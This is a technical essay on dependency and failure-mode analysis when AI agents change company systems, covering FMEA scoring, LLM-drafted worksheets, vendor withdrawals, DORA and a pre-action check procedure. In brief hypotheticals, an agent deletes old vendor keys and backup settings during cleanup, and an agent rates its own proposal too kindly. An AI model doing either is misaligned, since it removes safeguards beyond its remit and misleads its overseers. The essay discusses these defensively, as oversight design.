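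None of these studies measured how often two AI vendors are unavailable at the same time, and Ron and colleagues exclude network outages and crashes of external tools. Using 0.56 as the β for vendors A and B in the earlier formula would therefore be a mistake. Two vendors whose models misread the same tickets might run in different countries and almost never go down together, while two vendors with very different models might share a power source and both go down when it fails.

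The ticket company therefore needs a separate fault tree for correct answers. That tree includes parts the first one can leave out, such as a file of refund rules that both models read before replying. If an agent accidentally changes the refund period from 30 days to 3 while tidying the file, both vendors keep working and every ticket gets a reply, but customers who ask about refunds get the wrong answer from either model. The file was already a single point of failure for correct answers, so checking only for new single points would not flag the edit.

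## Listing and grading the ways a component can be lost

The ticket company's fault tree has one bottom event for each of the two new single points of failure: "gateway lost" and "master key lost". The tree shows that either event stops the tickets, but not what could cause it, whether anyone would get a warning, or what the company could do beforehand. Failure-mode analysis adds these details in a table. The table only needs to cover these two components, because the search has already picked out the ones that matter.

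### A worksheet for the gateway and the master key

Industrial worksheets trace each failure from cause to mode to effect. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, notes that the same event can be any of the three, depending on where in the chain the analyst looks. A closed account, for example, is an effect of an unpaid bill but a cause of unanswered tickets. The simplest rule is to start from the component the search found and write each mode as a noun and a verb, such as "master key expires".

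This worksheet assumes that an outside firm operates the gateway:

| Mode | Effect | Warning | Existing safeguard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway crashes | All replies stop | None | Operator restarts it | Keep a direct route to one vendor |
| Gateway reaches its usage limit | Replies stop, probably on a busy day | Rising usage | None | Set an alert well below the limit |
| Gateway supplies a changed model under the same name | Replies continue but may be wrong | None | None | Request a fixed version; send test questions daily |
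| Gateway's price rises | Replies continue until the budget runs out | Perhaps a notice in the post | Monthly budget review | Agree a price cap |
| Operator closes the account | All replies stop | Possibly none | None | Keep paid accounts with vendors A and B |
| Master key expires | All replies stop | Date known from the start | None | Name someone to renew it a month early |
| Administrator revokes the master key by mistake | All replies stop | None | New key takes five minutes | Keep a second valid key |
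| Thief copies the master key | Replies continue until the company revokes the key | Unusual spending | None | Keep a second valid key, stored elsewhere |

Only the first row describes an ordinary outage. In the other rows, the gateway's computers run normally, so a status page that reports crashes would show no problem.

Unlike in the other cases, when a key is stolen the company itself stops the tickets by revoking it. Before the move, it could have revoked a stolen key for vendor A and let vendor B answer. Now, revoking the master key cuts off both vendors until someone installs a new key, which gives the company a reason to leave a stolen key working. With a second valid key, staff can switch over before revoking the stolen one.

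Models A and B have no rows because they still back each other up. If the company used only one model, it would need a row for the vendor retiring it, because requests that name the retired model would fail even if the vendor, the account and the key were all fine. With two models, customers would notice nothing if vendor A retired its model, because the gateway would send every ticket to B. Model B would then be a single point of failure, and the company might not find out until B failed too.

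Most of the remedies make a loss rarer or easier to notice, but no less serious. Barsalou notes that better prevention and detection don't change the severity of a failure, and that reducing it takes a new design. A reminder makes the master key less likely to expire, but every ticket still stops if it does. Only a route that avoids the gateway and its key would make that expiry less serious.

### Scoring the rows

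A full worksheet can run to hundreds of rows, so engineers need some way of deciding which to deal with first. The traditional one is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

S is the severity of the effect, O is how often the cause occurs, and D is how hard it is to detect the problem in time. Each runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, so the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. Organisations can write their own tables defining each rating.

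Suppose the ticket company gives these ratings:

| Mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master key expires | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| Model's tone changes slightly under the same name | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 |

The failure in the first row would stop every ticket, although the company knows the date in advance. The failure in the second would make some replies sound a little stiff, and nobody would notice. The two scores are equal, but a manager with time for only one should deal with the key. Barsalou uses the same ratings for a car fault that could kill someone and one that customers would barely notice.

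Practitioners worked around this problem. According to Quality Digest (2020), the earlier car-industry method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

#### What is wrong with multiplying ranks

The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. According to an article on measurement in Quality Digest, multiplication only makes sense on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. The Celsius scale has no true zero, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

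The choice of numbers can even reverse the order of two rows. A row rated 9, 2 and 2 has an RPN of 36, and a row rated 3, 4 and 4 has an RPN of 48, so the second ranks higher. If the same ten levels are numbered from 11 to 20 instead of from 1 to 10, they stay in the same order, but the products become 19 × 12 × 12 = 2,736 and 13 × 14 × 14 = 2,548, so the first row ranks higher. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) says the method is well documented and easy to apply, but calls it "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

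#### Action priority

In 2019 two car-industry bodies, America's AIAG and Germany's VDA, published a joint handbook that drops the multiplication. AIAG (2019) and VDA QMC (2023) both describe its "action priority" as a replacement for the RPN. The analyst looks up the three ratings in a table and reads off a priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another standard for failure-mode analysis, later added the method.

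High means the team must act or write down a strong justification for leaving things as they are. Medium means it should do one or the other, and Low leaves the choice to the team. In the ticket company's example, the expiring key is High and the change of tone is Low. Barsalou gives three more rows that all have an RPN of 100:

| S | O | D | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | High |
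| 2 | 10 | 5 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | Low |

A lookup table avoids the objection about ranks, because renumbering the levels would not move a failure to a different cell. It still depends on judgement, because somebody had to decide what each cell should contain instead of how to do the arithmetic.

The new method may not reduce the work. Barsalou generated 10,000 random sets of ratings, of which 3,199 were High under the new method and 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a threshold some organisations use. A team that acted on the Medium sets as well as the High ones would have slightly more to address than a team using the RPN threshold. Real worksheets don't contain random ratings, so these proportions may not hold in practice.

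Action priority can underrate a single point of failure, because a failure with severity 8 and occurrence 1 is Low, however hard it is to detect. The ticket company might well give those ratings to the closure of its gateway account, which would stop every ticket but has never happened. The occurrence rating would also be little more than a guess.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014), a set of slides on software defects, partly deals with this by counting recovery time under occurrence. A rare closure that took three weeks to fix would then get a higher rating. But a single number for both frequency and duration doesn't show which is the problem, and replacement time decides whether a single point of failure is indispensable. It is better to record replacement time separately and use action priority only to choose which row to work on first. A Low rating is not a reason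 to drop a single point of failure from the list.

### What language models add and leave out

Filling in worksheets is slow, so researchers have tried using LLMs to do it. None of the studies below analysed a change to a company's cloud systems, so their results apply here only by analogy.

The most detailed comparison with experts comes from medicine. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied a web program that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed it twice, and one analysis had found 290 failure modes. A team of physicists, engineers and software developers asked four LLMs, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for failure modes the experts had missed. The models produced 190. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79.

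The three failures the team rated most dangerous all involved people. In one, staff skip a safety check because they assume the software has already done it. In another, everyone expects a colleague to take responsibility. In the third, nobody is assigned to check the outlines the software draws on a scan. The ticket company could easily have the same problem with its master key if the agent created the key and each administrator assumed somebody else would renew it.

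Team members helped the models produce the 79 modes by steering them through many rounds of questions and giving some of the models the program's manuals. The study also can't show how many of the modes in the experts' earlier analyses the models would have missed, because the team removed every mode found in those analyses and counted only the ones the models added.

#### Their scores

The models in the radiotherapy study also rated each mode, and the experts then rated the same modes without consulting the models' scores.

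| Average rating | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection (higher is harder to detect) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models gave more cautious scores than the experts and also ranked the failure modes differently, so a company can't correct the scores just by scaling them down. Nair and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with a concordance index, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and got 0.53. The models were useful for suggesting failure modes, but at least by the experts' standard, they were of almost no help in deciding which mattered most.

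A 2025 review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, also lists inconsistent scores as a weakness of LLMs. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams found a similar split between suggesting and judging in an older study, *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* They had ChatGPT 3.5 analyse six consumer products, including hammers and bath toys. Product safety professionals thought it was better at brainstorming than at other tasks, but found its guidance generic and occasionally outlandish.

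#### Omissions and invented details

Results are better when the model starts from a description of the system. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, had LLMs read architecture diagrams, list the components and fill in a complete worksheet, including ratings. Accuracy was 70–90% when measured against expert-validated answers, but lower when the diagrams were badly drawn. The models also could not reliably come up with new ways to detect a failure. For the ticket company, this would mean checking the "warning" and "remedy" columns with particular care.

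*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) measured how fully an LLM's reports on aircraft engine faults covered the known links from cause to effect. Coverage was 34% when the model relied on its own knowledge and 71% when it was given a failure-mode table. The table also reduced invented details by about a fifth; most invented details were references to sensors that had played no part in the diagnosis. Explaining a fault is a different task from predicting one, but the result suggests that a model should start from an existing table if the company has one. Even then, it can omit nearly a third of the relevant material.

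Errors like these can be hard to spot because the documents look professional. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents written by LLMs with documents written by experts. The best LLM documents closely resembled the experts' in wording, but a manual comparison found that LLMs had made estimates with no basis and written overly specific requirements.

#### Fault trees

An LLM can also get the logic wrong when it drafts a fault tree. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes asking Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system with three components, two of which must work. Such a system stops when any two components fail, so its minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Copilot's tree looked plausible but left out {B, C}, so it implied that the system could never stop while A worked. A current model would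 probably get an example this small right, but the same error would be much harder to spot in a tree with hundreds of gates.

*Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring these mistakes by comparing the minimal cut sets of the model's tree with those of an expert's tree, because two trees can look different and still mean the same thing. Precision is the share of the model's cut sets that are correct, and recall is the share of the expert's cut sets that the model found. Copilot's tree has a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%. When looking for single points of failure, the company could calculate recall only for cut sets of order one, since missing one gateway matters more than missing many pairs.

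Their system, designed at Idaho National Laboratory for nuclear reactors, also gives the LLM less to do. The model extracts components and their relationships from a description, then picks failure modes from a fixed list. For a pump, the list might include "fails to start" and "fails to run". An engineer reviews the result, and fixed rules turn it into a fault tree. The researchers have not yet tested the system on real cases.

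Other studies keep people in charge of more of the work. Shentu and Trapp (2025) let an LLM suggest extra causes for a fault tree that a human has already drawn, and applied this to a car's lane-keeping system. *JFTA-Bench* covers 126 scenarios. Three have handwritten example trees, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the trees for the rest, but experts reviewed every draft before it went into the benchmark.

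### When the agent analyses its own proposal

Having the ticket company's agent fill in the worksheet would be convenient, because it already knows what it changed, but it would also be risky. If the agent didn't think about the key's expiry date while planning the move, it may well not think of it while filling in the table. An agent that has learned to get its tasks finished might also rate its own proposal too kindly. The models in the radiotherapy study were too harsh instead, but they were rating somebody else's system and had nothing to gain from its approval.

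*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) treats the analysing model as a possible source of danger. The researchers built a tool for STPA, a related method that looks for unsafe instructions passing between the parts of a system, and used the tool to analyse its own design. They then counted how many of eight principles for governing such tools, such as logging every model call, came up in the analysis. The analysis from a pair of leading models covered all eight, and the analysis from a weaker pair covered three. A capable model can therefore identify at least some dangers in a design it is part of. But the scoring only checked for matching words, so it doesn't show whether the analysis was sound.

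Their tool also has a feature that would suit the ticket company. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination that the method requires, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. The model therefore can't overlook an awkward entry, although it can still fill it with nonsense.

Applied to an agent's proposal, this suggests dividing the work:

- Ordinary software supplies the list of new single points of failure, so the agent can't leave one out of the table.
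- A fixed list supplies the modes to consider. The agent may add modes but not delete any, which makes use of the models' talent for brainstorming.
- Each answer cites evidence, such as a setting or a contract, or says "unknown".
- The company's own rules, or a person, set the priorities. The agent's ratings don't decide anything.

A second model could check the answers, but leading models make many of the same mistakes, so its agreement would be less useful than checking the evidence directly.

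### Five questions for each new single point

A full worksheet is too long for every small change. A shorter form could ask five questions about each new single point of failure. Here are possible answers for the master key:

| Question | Answer for the master key | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who could switch it off or withdraw it? | Two administrators and the gateway's operator | List of administrators; contract |
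| Which date, limit or unpaid bill could stop it? | It expires in March; usage limit unknown | Key settings |
| Could it keep working while the replies get worse, the cost rises or a thief uses it? | Yes, a thief could use it | No spending alert exists |
| How much warning would there be, and who would get it? | An email 30 days before expiry, to an address nobody reads | Account settings |
| What could do its job today, and when did someone last test that? | Nothing; the agent deleted the old vendor keys | The agent's plan |

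A program could fill in the expiry date and the list of administrators from the settings. A model could look for notice periods in the contract and quote the clause it relied on. Only the company's staff can say whether anybody reads the warning emails, and if nobody does, they can fix that the same day by changing the address.

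## Whether a lost component can be replaced in time

The ticket company can reissue a revoked master key in five minutes, but if the gateway's operator closes the company's account, the company might need a week to find another gateway, connect both vendors to it and test the result. Either component is indispensable if replacing it takes longer than the outage the company can tolerate.

### The test

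Replacement time has five parts:

R = t(detect) + t(choose) + t(move) + t(adapt) + t(test)

To replace a lost component, someone has to detect the loss, choose a substitute, move data and credentials to it, adapt the instructions and tools written for the old component, and test the result. If some of these steps can run in parallel, the total time is set by the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another.

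A vendor that gives advance notice, N, lets the company do some of this work while the old component still runs. The outage is then R − N, or zero if N is larger. A single point of failure is indispensable if

R − N > T

where T is the tolerable outage.

N depends on how the company loses the component. The same vendor might announce a model's retirement six months ahead but close an account for suspected fraud without warning, so it is safest to use the shortest notice that seems plausible. Notice also counts only from the day somebody acts on it, so N is zero if the warning goes to an address nobody reads.

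The estimate of R should assume that the old vendor gives no help. A company that keeps its only copy of past tickets with vendor A can export them in an hour while the account is open, but may not be able to export them at all once A has closed it. It is also unwise to shorten R in the hope that the lost component will come back. If a replacement takes ten days and the company waits eight days before starting on it, the company goes eighteen days without replies.

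### One model, used in two ways

Suppose the ticket company used only vendor A and could leave tickets unanswered for two days while staff handled urgent ones by phone. In one version of its software, each request contains the ticket and the company's instructions, in a format that many vendors accept. In the other, the company has trained a custom version of A's model on old replies, stores its help articles in A's search service, and uses A's tools to look up orders. The times below are invented but plausible.

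| Step | Standard interface | Vendor's own tools and storage |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the loss | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Choose a substitute and open an account | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Move data and credentials | 45 minutes | 5 days |
| Adapt instructions and tools | 5 hours | 10 days |
| Test | 14 hours | 4 days |
| Total | 1 day | About 21 days |

If vendor A disappears without notice, only the first version is working again within the two days, so A is indispensable to the second. With 76 days' notice, A is indispensable to neither. But if nobody reads the notice for the first 60 days, only 16 days remain for the 21 days of work the second version needs. Replies then stop for five days, which is longer than the two-day limit, so A is again indispensable to that version.

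If the company could tolerate only an hour without replies, replacing the component would take too long, even with the standard interface, unless somebody had already opened and tested a second account.

A shared format also does not guarantee that a replacement will work without further changes. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would stop accepting requests on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for system administrators, advises that changing the model's name is enough for most programs. Other programs need more work, even though the old and new models come from the same vendor. GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a setting for how much the model reasons, but that setting is not listed for two of the recommended replacements. One of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, can use tools only through a newer interface.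 Custom versions of the retiring models stop on the same day as the originals.

A replacement can also cost more. Terra, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output. A company with a fixed monthly budget might complete the switch and use up that budget a week later.

The tests may also depend on the vendor. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 30 November as the retirement date for OpenAI's Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models' answers. A company that kept its test questions only there would lose them eleven days before it lost the old models, when it needed the questions to check a replacement.

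Google handles some model retirements differently. From 1 December, it automatically redirects requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, so programs keep working, but answers, speed and cost can change. The replacement time is zero if the function is "tickets get a reply", but if it is "tickets get a correct reply", the company may need weeks just to detect a problem.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

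Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners, on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no specific details of the security concern.

The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, even American companies with only American staff. An analyst who asks who could withdraw a component therefore also has to ask whether they could limit the withdrawal to the users they meant to exclude.

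Ashish Tandon, who runs the security firm Indusface, said in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that access to a technology people "ran in production" disappeared "inside ninety minutes". Anthropic's statement gives the time the order arrived but not the time of the shutdown, so the ninety-minute figure comes only from Tandon. Even ninety minutes would be almost no notice for a company that needs a day to switch.

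The damage was probably smaller than Tandon's description suggests, because few companies could have moved essential work to a model within three days of its release. Anthropic's other models also stayed available. A company that had adopted Fable 5 on the first day and kept its old settings could return to its previous model almost immediately. If an agent had deleted those settings during a cleanup, the company would have had to rebuild them first.

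The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. The version of the ticket software that needs 21 days to switch would have regained access to Fable 5 before the substitute was ready. Nobody could have planned on that in June, because Anthropic had promised only to restore access "as soon as possible".

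The model also came back with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that relied on Fable 5 for coding therefore had to test the model again, much as it would have tested a substitute.

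### Seventy-six days' notice for Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets developers choose among AI models from several vendors. SpaceX bought it in August 2026. Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, which was the longest notice the contract provided. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI argued in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Elon Musk's firms had broken its terms before.

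The 76 days' notice covered only the models Cursor already had. OpenAI refused to supply future ones, including GPT-6 Astra, so anyone counting on Astra in Cursor got no notice.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes three options for customers: connecting their own OpenAI key to Cursor, installing OpenAI's coding extension in the editor, or choosing another vendor's model. Using their own key would have restored chat and some agent work, but not autocomplete, background agents, scheduled automations or Cursor's command-line tool. A developer who asked questions in chat could have switched in minutes, but a company whose nightly automation used an OpenAI model would have needed to move the job to another model or rebuild it elsewhere.

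In The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Cursor co-founder Michael Truell plays down the loss, putting OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%. Truell had a reason to make the share sound small, but even an accurate average is little help in judging how much a particular customer relied on OpenAI. Every customer might have used OpenAI for 5% of their work, or 5% of customers might have used it for everything.

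The cutoff never happened. OpenAI announced a temporary extension on 12 November, and at the end of the month Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that it still had not given an end date. The two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

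A customer who did nothing for three months therefore lost nothing, but this was luck and does not show that the customer could have switched in time. The reports of the extension and the new agreement do not include a count of customers who had moved away by then. The extension also made planning harder in one respect. Until 12 November, customers knew how many days they had left, but for the next twenty days OpenAI could have ended access at any time, so a cautious customer had to set N to zero.

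Cursor's role was much like that of the ticket company's gateway. It let developers switch models easily, but then a vendor fell out with Cursor's new owner. Vendor A could likewise stop serving the gateway's operator, even if it had no complaint against the ticket company. The agent deleted the company's own key for A, so the company would have to create another and reconnect its software before it could use A directly.

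European law gives little help to customers whose provider stops serving them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have been able to switch providers on two months' notice and move their data and applications within 30 days. These rules protect only customers who choose to leave, and it is unsettled whether the rules cover access to an AI model at all.

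### What EU law requires of financial firms

Banks, insurers and other financial firms have stricter duties under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It is the closest thing in law to the test above, although it covers technology suppliers in general and does not mention AI agents.

DORA's strictest rules on suppliers apply to "critical or important functions", which Article 3(22) defines roughly as functions whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. For an insurer, these would surely include paying claims but not drafting advertisements. Article 12(6) requires firms to set a recovery time objective for each function, which is close to the length of outage the firm can tolerate.

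Article 28(4) requires a firm to assess the risks, including concentration risk, before it signs a contract with a technology supplier. Article 3(29) defines concentration risk as depending on one critical supplier, or several related ones, so heavily that a failure could endanger the firm's critical functions or the stability of the financial system. Under Article 29(1), the firm must consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable" and whether the firm would have several contracts for critical functions with the same supplier or closely connected ones. The firm may still sign the contract in either case, but it has to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using a different supplier. Article 29(2) also requires it to consider the risks of subcontracting.

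Article 28(8) requires a firm to have an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business. It must cover the supplier failing, the supplier's quality declining and the contract ending.

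Article 30(3)(f) requires the contract to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves. This guarantees a minimum value for the test's N when a contract ends. It would not have helped with Fable 5, because Anthropic could not lawfully have kept serving a European bank's staff during the suspension. It also would not have obliged OpenAI to keep serving a bank that used OpenAI's models through Cursor, because the bank's contract would have been with Cursor.

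Much of this translates into questions about a single change:

| Provision | Question about the agent's proposal |
|---|---|
| Article 28(4) | Does the new supplier support a function the firm cannot do without? |
| Article 29(1)(a) | How long would it take to replace this supplier if it gave no notice? |
| Article 29(1)(b) | Which other critical functions already rely on this supplier, its parent company or its reseller? |
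| Article 29(2) | Whose models and servers does the supplier itself rent? |
| Article 28(8) | What would take over, can the firm get its data out, and when did someone last try? |
| Article 30(3)(f) | How long must the supplier keep serving the firm after the contract ends? |

An agent that opens an account on a website will usually accept the vendor's standard terms, which may well be unfavorable on the last question. The agent can read those terms, but a lawyer would have to negotiate better ones.

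#### How supervisors choose critical providers

Under Article 31, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, designate as critical the suppliers that matter to the whole financial system. They consider how much damage a large failure would do across the system, how important the firms that rely on the supplier are, how far those firms' critical functions ultimately depend on it (including through subcontractors), and how hard it would be to replace. The last criterion covers both a lack of real alternatives and the cost, time and risk of moving data and work to another supplier.

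The evidence comes largely from the registers of supplier contracts that Article 28(3) requires every firm to keep. The authorities published the first list of critical providers in November 2025. Its 19 companies included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the three authorities becomes the "lead overseer" of each provider and can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations under Article 35.

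Designating a provider does not keep a particular model running. A bank that used Fable 5 through Amazon, a designated provider, got the model back later than people who used Anthropic's own website.

### Whether AI makes switching easier

An agent that can add a gateway in an afternoon can presumably also remove one. If agents can rewrite a company's software for a new vendor quickly enough, many components that look indispensable today will become replaceable. The opposing view is that the company would then depend on the model and tools that do the rewriting instead of on a software vendor.

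There is a reasonable case for the first view. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) reviews what coding agents can do and finds that language models work best on tasks that are modular, well specified and similar to their training data. Replacing one vendor's interface with another's often fits that description, particularly if the company has tests that show whether the new version works. Performance falls when requirements are ambiguous or several systems must work together, as they do in the ticket software that uses A's search, storage and tools.

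Klotz is nevertheless closer to the second view. A company that builds its own software with agents owns the code, but it depends on outside AI infrastructure to develop and maintain it. Klotz calls this a hybrid of making and buying. By a common rule of thumb, 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after initial development, from running, maintaining and extending it. A company that leaves a vendor by having an agent write a replacement will therefore still need an agent, or engineers who understand the new code.

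Klotz notes that established software firms also build AI into their products in ways that raise switching costs, for example by adapting the product to each customer's habits and procedures. The ticket company would lose more by leaving a support tool that is closely adapted to how it likes to answer customers.

Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, also argues that AI-based software production creates new path dependencies, in which earlier choices narrow later ones, and that control over the means of producing software becomes strategically important. Schieferdecker describes how agents come to work from specifications, stored context, memory and written policies. A company that changed agents would have to move all of these. Plain-text specifications should move easily and might make switching easier, because a new agent could rebuild the software from them,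 but memories in one vendor's private format might not be transferable at all.

Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures how long a real company took to switch with or without an agent, but the five parts of replacement time show what their disagreement depends on. Suppose an agent cuts the adapting step from ten days to one for the ticket software that uses A's own tools. The total falls from 21 days to 12. If the tolerable outage is two days, A is still indispensable, because opening accounts, moving data and testing take too long by themselves. If it is two weeks, the same saving makes A replaceable. Faster coding therefore makes A replaceable only where coding time was what pushed the total over the limit. For the version with the standard interface, A was already replaceable, and the agent saves at most five hours.

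The agent doing the repair must still work after the component is lost. If it also runs on vendor A's model, the estimate for the adapting step goes from one day back to ten, or longer if the staff are out of practice. The company should check which model and account its agent needs before using the shorter estimate.

Cursor's customers could easily replace the model by choosing another from a menu in the editor. The automations and background agents were harder to replace because they were part of Cursor's own tooling and did not work with a customer's OpenAI key.

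### When every firm needs the same substitute

So far, each company has switched alone. Suppose vendors A and B each have a thousand customers like the ticket company, and B has enough computing capacity to take on 20% more. Each of A's customers can move to B in a day and tolerate two days without replies. One customer moving from A adds only 0.1% to B's load, so a check at any one of them correctly finds that A is replaceable.

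If A fails, all thousand of its customers move to B at once. Demand on B doubles to 2,000 customers, but it has capacity for only 1,200. If B shares its capacity equally, everyone gets 60% of what they need, including customers who never used A. If B serves its existing customers first, the newcomers get 20% of what they need.

Administrative work can cause a similar queue. If B's staff must approve a higher usage limit for each newcomer and can handle 50 a day, the last firm waits 20 days. Firms approved on the first day are back within their two days, but the other 950 are too late, even though each one's exit plan was accurate when tested alone. A firm's replacement time depends partly on how many others are replacing the same thing, and a map of its own system won't include that number.

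Moves between models from the same vendor are less dangerous. OpenAI recommends three models to replace the six that leave in December, so many customers will end up on the same substitutes. But they had six months to move, and OpenAI can presumably reuse the computers that ran the old models. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the hardware that had served it could in principle serve older Claude models. But if a vendor's data centres go down, nobody can use its hardware or its models.

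Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown responded to the notice by promising to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. If OpenAI's share of traffic really was 5%, spreading it over the remaining vendors would have been manageable, but spreading half the traffic would have been harder.

Agents may make these pile-ups more likely, since they tend to favour the same few vendors and could easily recommend the same backup to every company that asks. Supervisors can see this pattern more easily than any single firm can. The official template for DORA's registers has a field for alternative suppliers, so the authorities could in principle count how many banks name the same one, but no comparable register covers ticket companies.

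A single firm can at least ask vendor B whether its contract guarantees capacity during a rush, and treat B as a doubtful backup if it does not. TecAdmin suggests running an open model on the company's own server to avoid forced retirements. This also spares the company from competing for a vendor's capacity during an outage, but only if it already has the server, because many firms trying to rent one at that point would be competing for the same chips.

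## Running the check inside an agent's planning loop

An agent that tidies up a company's systems may propose 200 actions in an afternoon. Most, such as reading a log, running a test or rewording a help article, change nothing that any function relies on. Filling in a worksheet and estimating replacement times for every action would take far longer than the work itself. The search for new single points of failure has to run before each action, but the rest of the analysis is needed only if the search finds one.

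### A staged procedure

The procedure below takes almost no time on harmless actions and calls a language model only when nothing else shows what an action would do. `current` is the dependency model of the current system, and `approved` is the model of the last state accepted by a person or under the company's rules.

```
procedure CHECK(action, current, approved):

    # Stage 1: filter by rule
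    if action is on the list of actions that change no dependency:
        return "carry on"

    # Stage 2: describe the change
    change = declared_effects(action)
    if change is incomplete:
        change = change + ask_language_model(action)   # slow; label "inferred"

    # Stage 3: look for single points of failure
    after = copy of current with change applied
    for each function f that the change could affect:
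        S = single_points(after, f)
        new_since_last_step     = S − single_points(current, f)
        new_since_last_approval = S − single_points(approved, f)
        if either list is not empty:
            report f and both lists

    if anything was reported: return "hold"
    return "carry on"

when an action succeeds:           current  = after
when someone accepts the result:   approved = after
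```

The first stage should list harmless actions, not dangerous ones, so that any action not on the list goes to the next stage. The entries also have to be narrow. "Edit a settings file" is too broad, because the file that sets the support software's logging level also contains the gateway's address.

Rules that match text can misfire. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that checks a local agent's commands against written rules. In one of its 14 tests, the agent wanted to delete a temporary folder, and AgentWall should have asked the user. It refused instead, because the command began with the same characters as one that deletes the whole disk. That error was on the safe side, but a dependency filter with an equally loose rule for harmless actions would let through changes that need checking. The company can estimate how often this happens by running the later stages of the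 check on a random one in fifty of the actions the filter lets through.

The second stage needs a language model mainly for shell commands. The model can suggest which dependencies a command would change, but models have made many mistakes when extracting dependencies from documents. It is often better to ask the agent to propose the same change as a Terraform plan.

The third stage uses the one-pass calculation. The software can store the lists for `current` and `approved`, so each affected function needs only one new calculation. If an action fails halfway, neither the old model nor the new one matches the system, so the software has to read the system's state again before the next check.

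### How CloudCanary avoids starting again

The most thorough test of auditing at every update comes from CloudCanary, which Zhai and colleagues presented in 2020. It looks for more than single points of failure, listing the top k minimal cut sets (usually the smallest) for each version of a service. The speed tests used k = 50.

CloudCanary saves time by recognising the branches of a fault tree that an update left alone. It gives each branch a hash, a short code calculated from the branch's contents. The hash of a gate comes from the hashes of its inputs:

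h(B) = h(h(E) || h(F))

where E and F are the inputs of gate B, and || means joining two codes end to end. If the ticket company had replaced vendor B's key before the gateway move, the hash would have changed for the key, for route B and for everything above route B. Route A would have kept its hash, so the software could have reused the result it had stored for that route.

An audit then works like this:

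1. When the service launches, CloudCanary analyses the whole tree and every branch in it. It stores each branch's cut sets under the branch's hash.
2. After an update, it works down the new tree from the top. If it finds a branch's hash in the store, it skips the whole branch.
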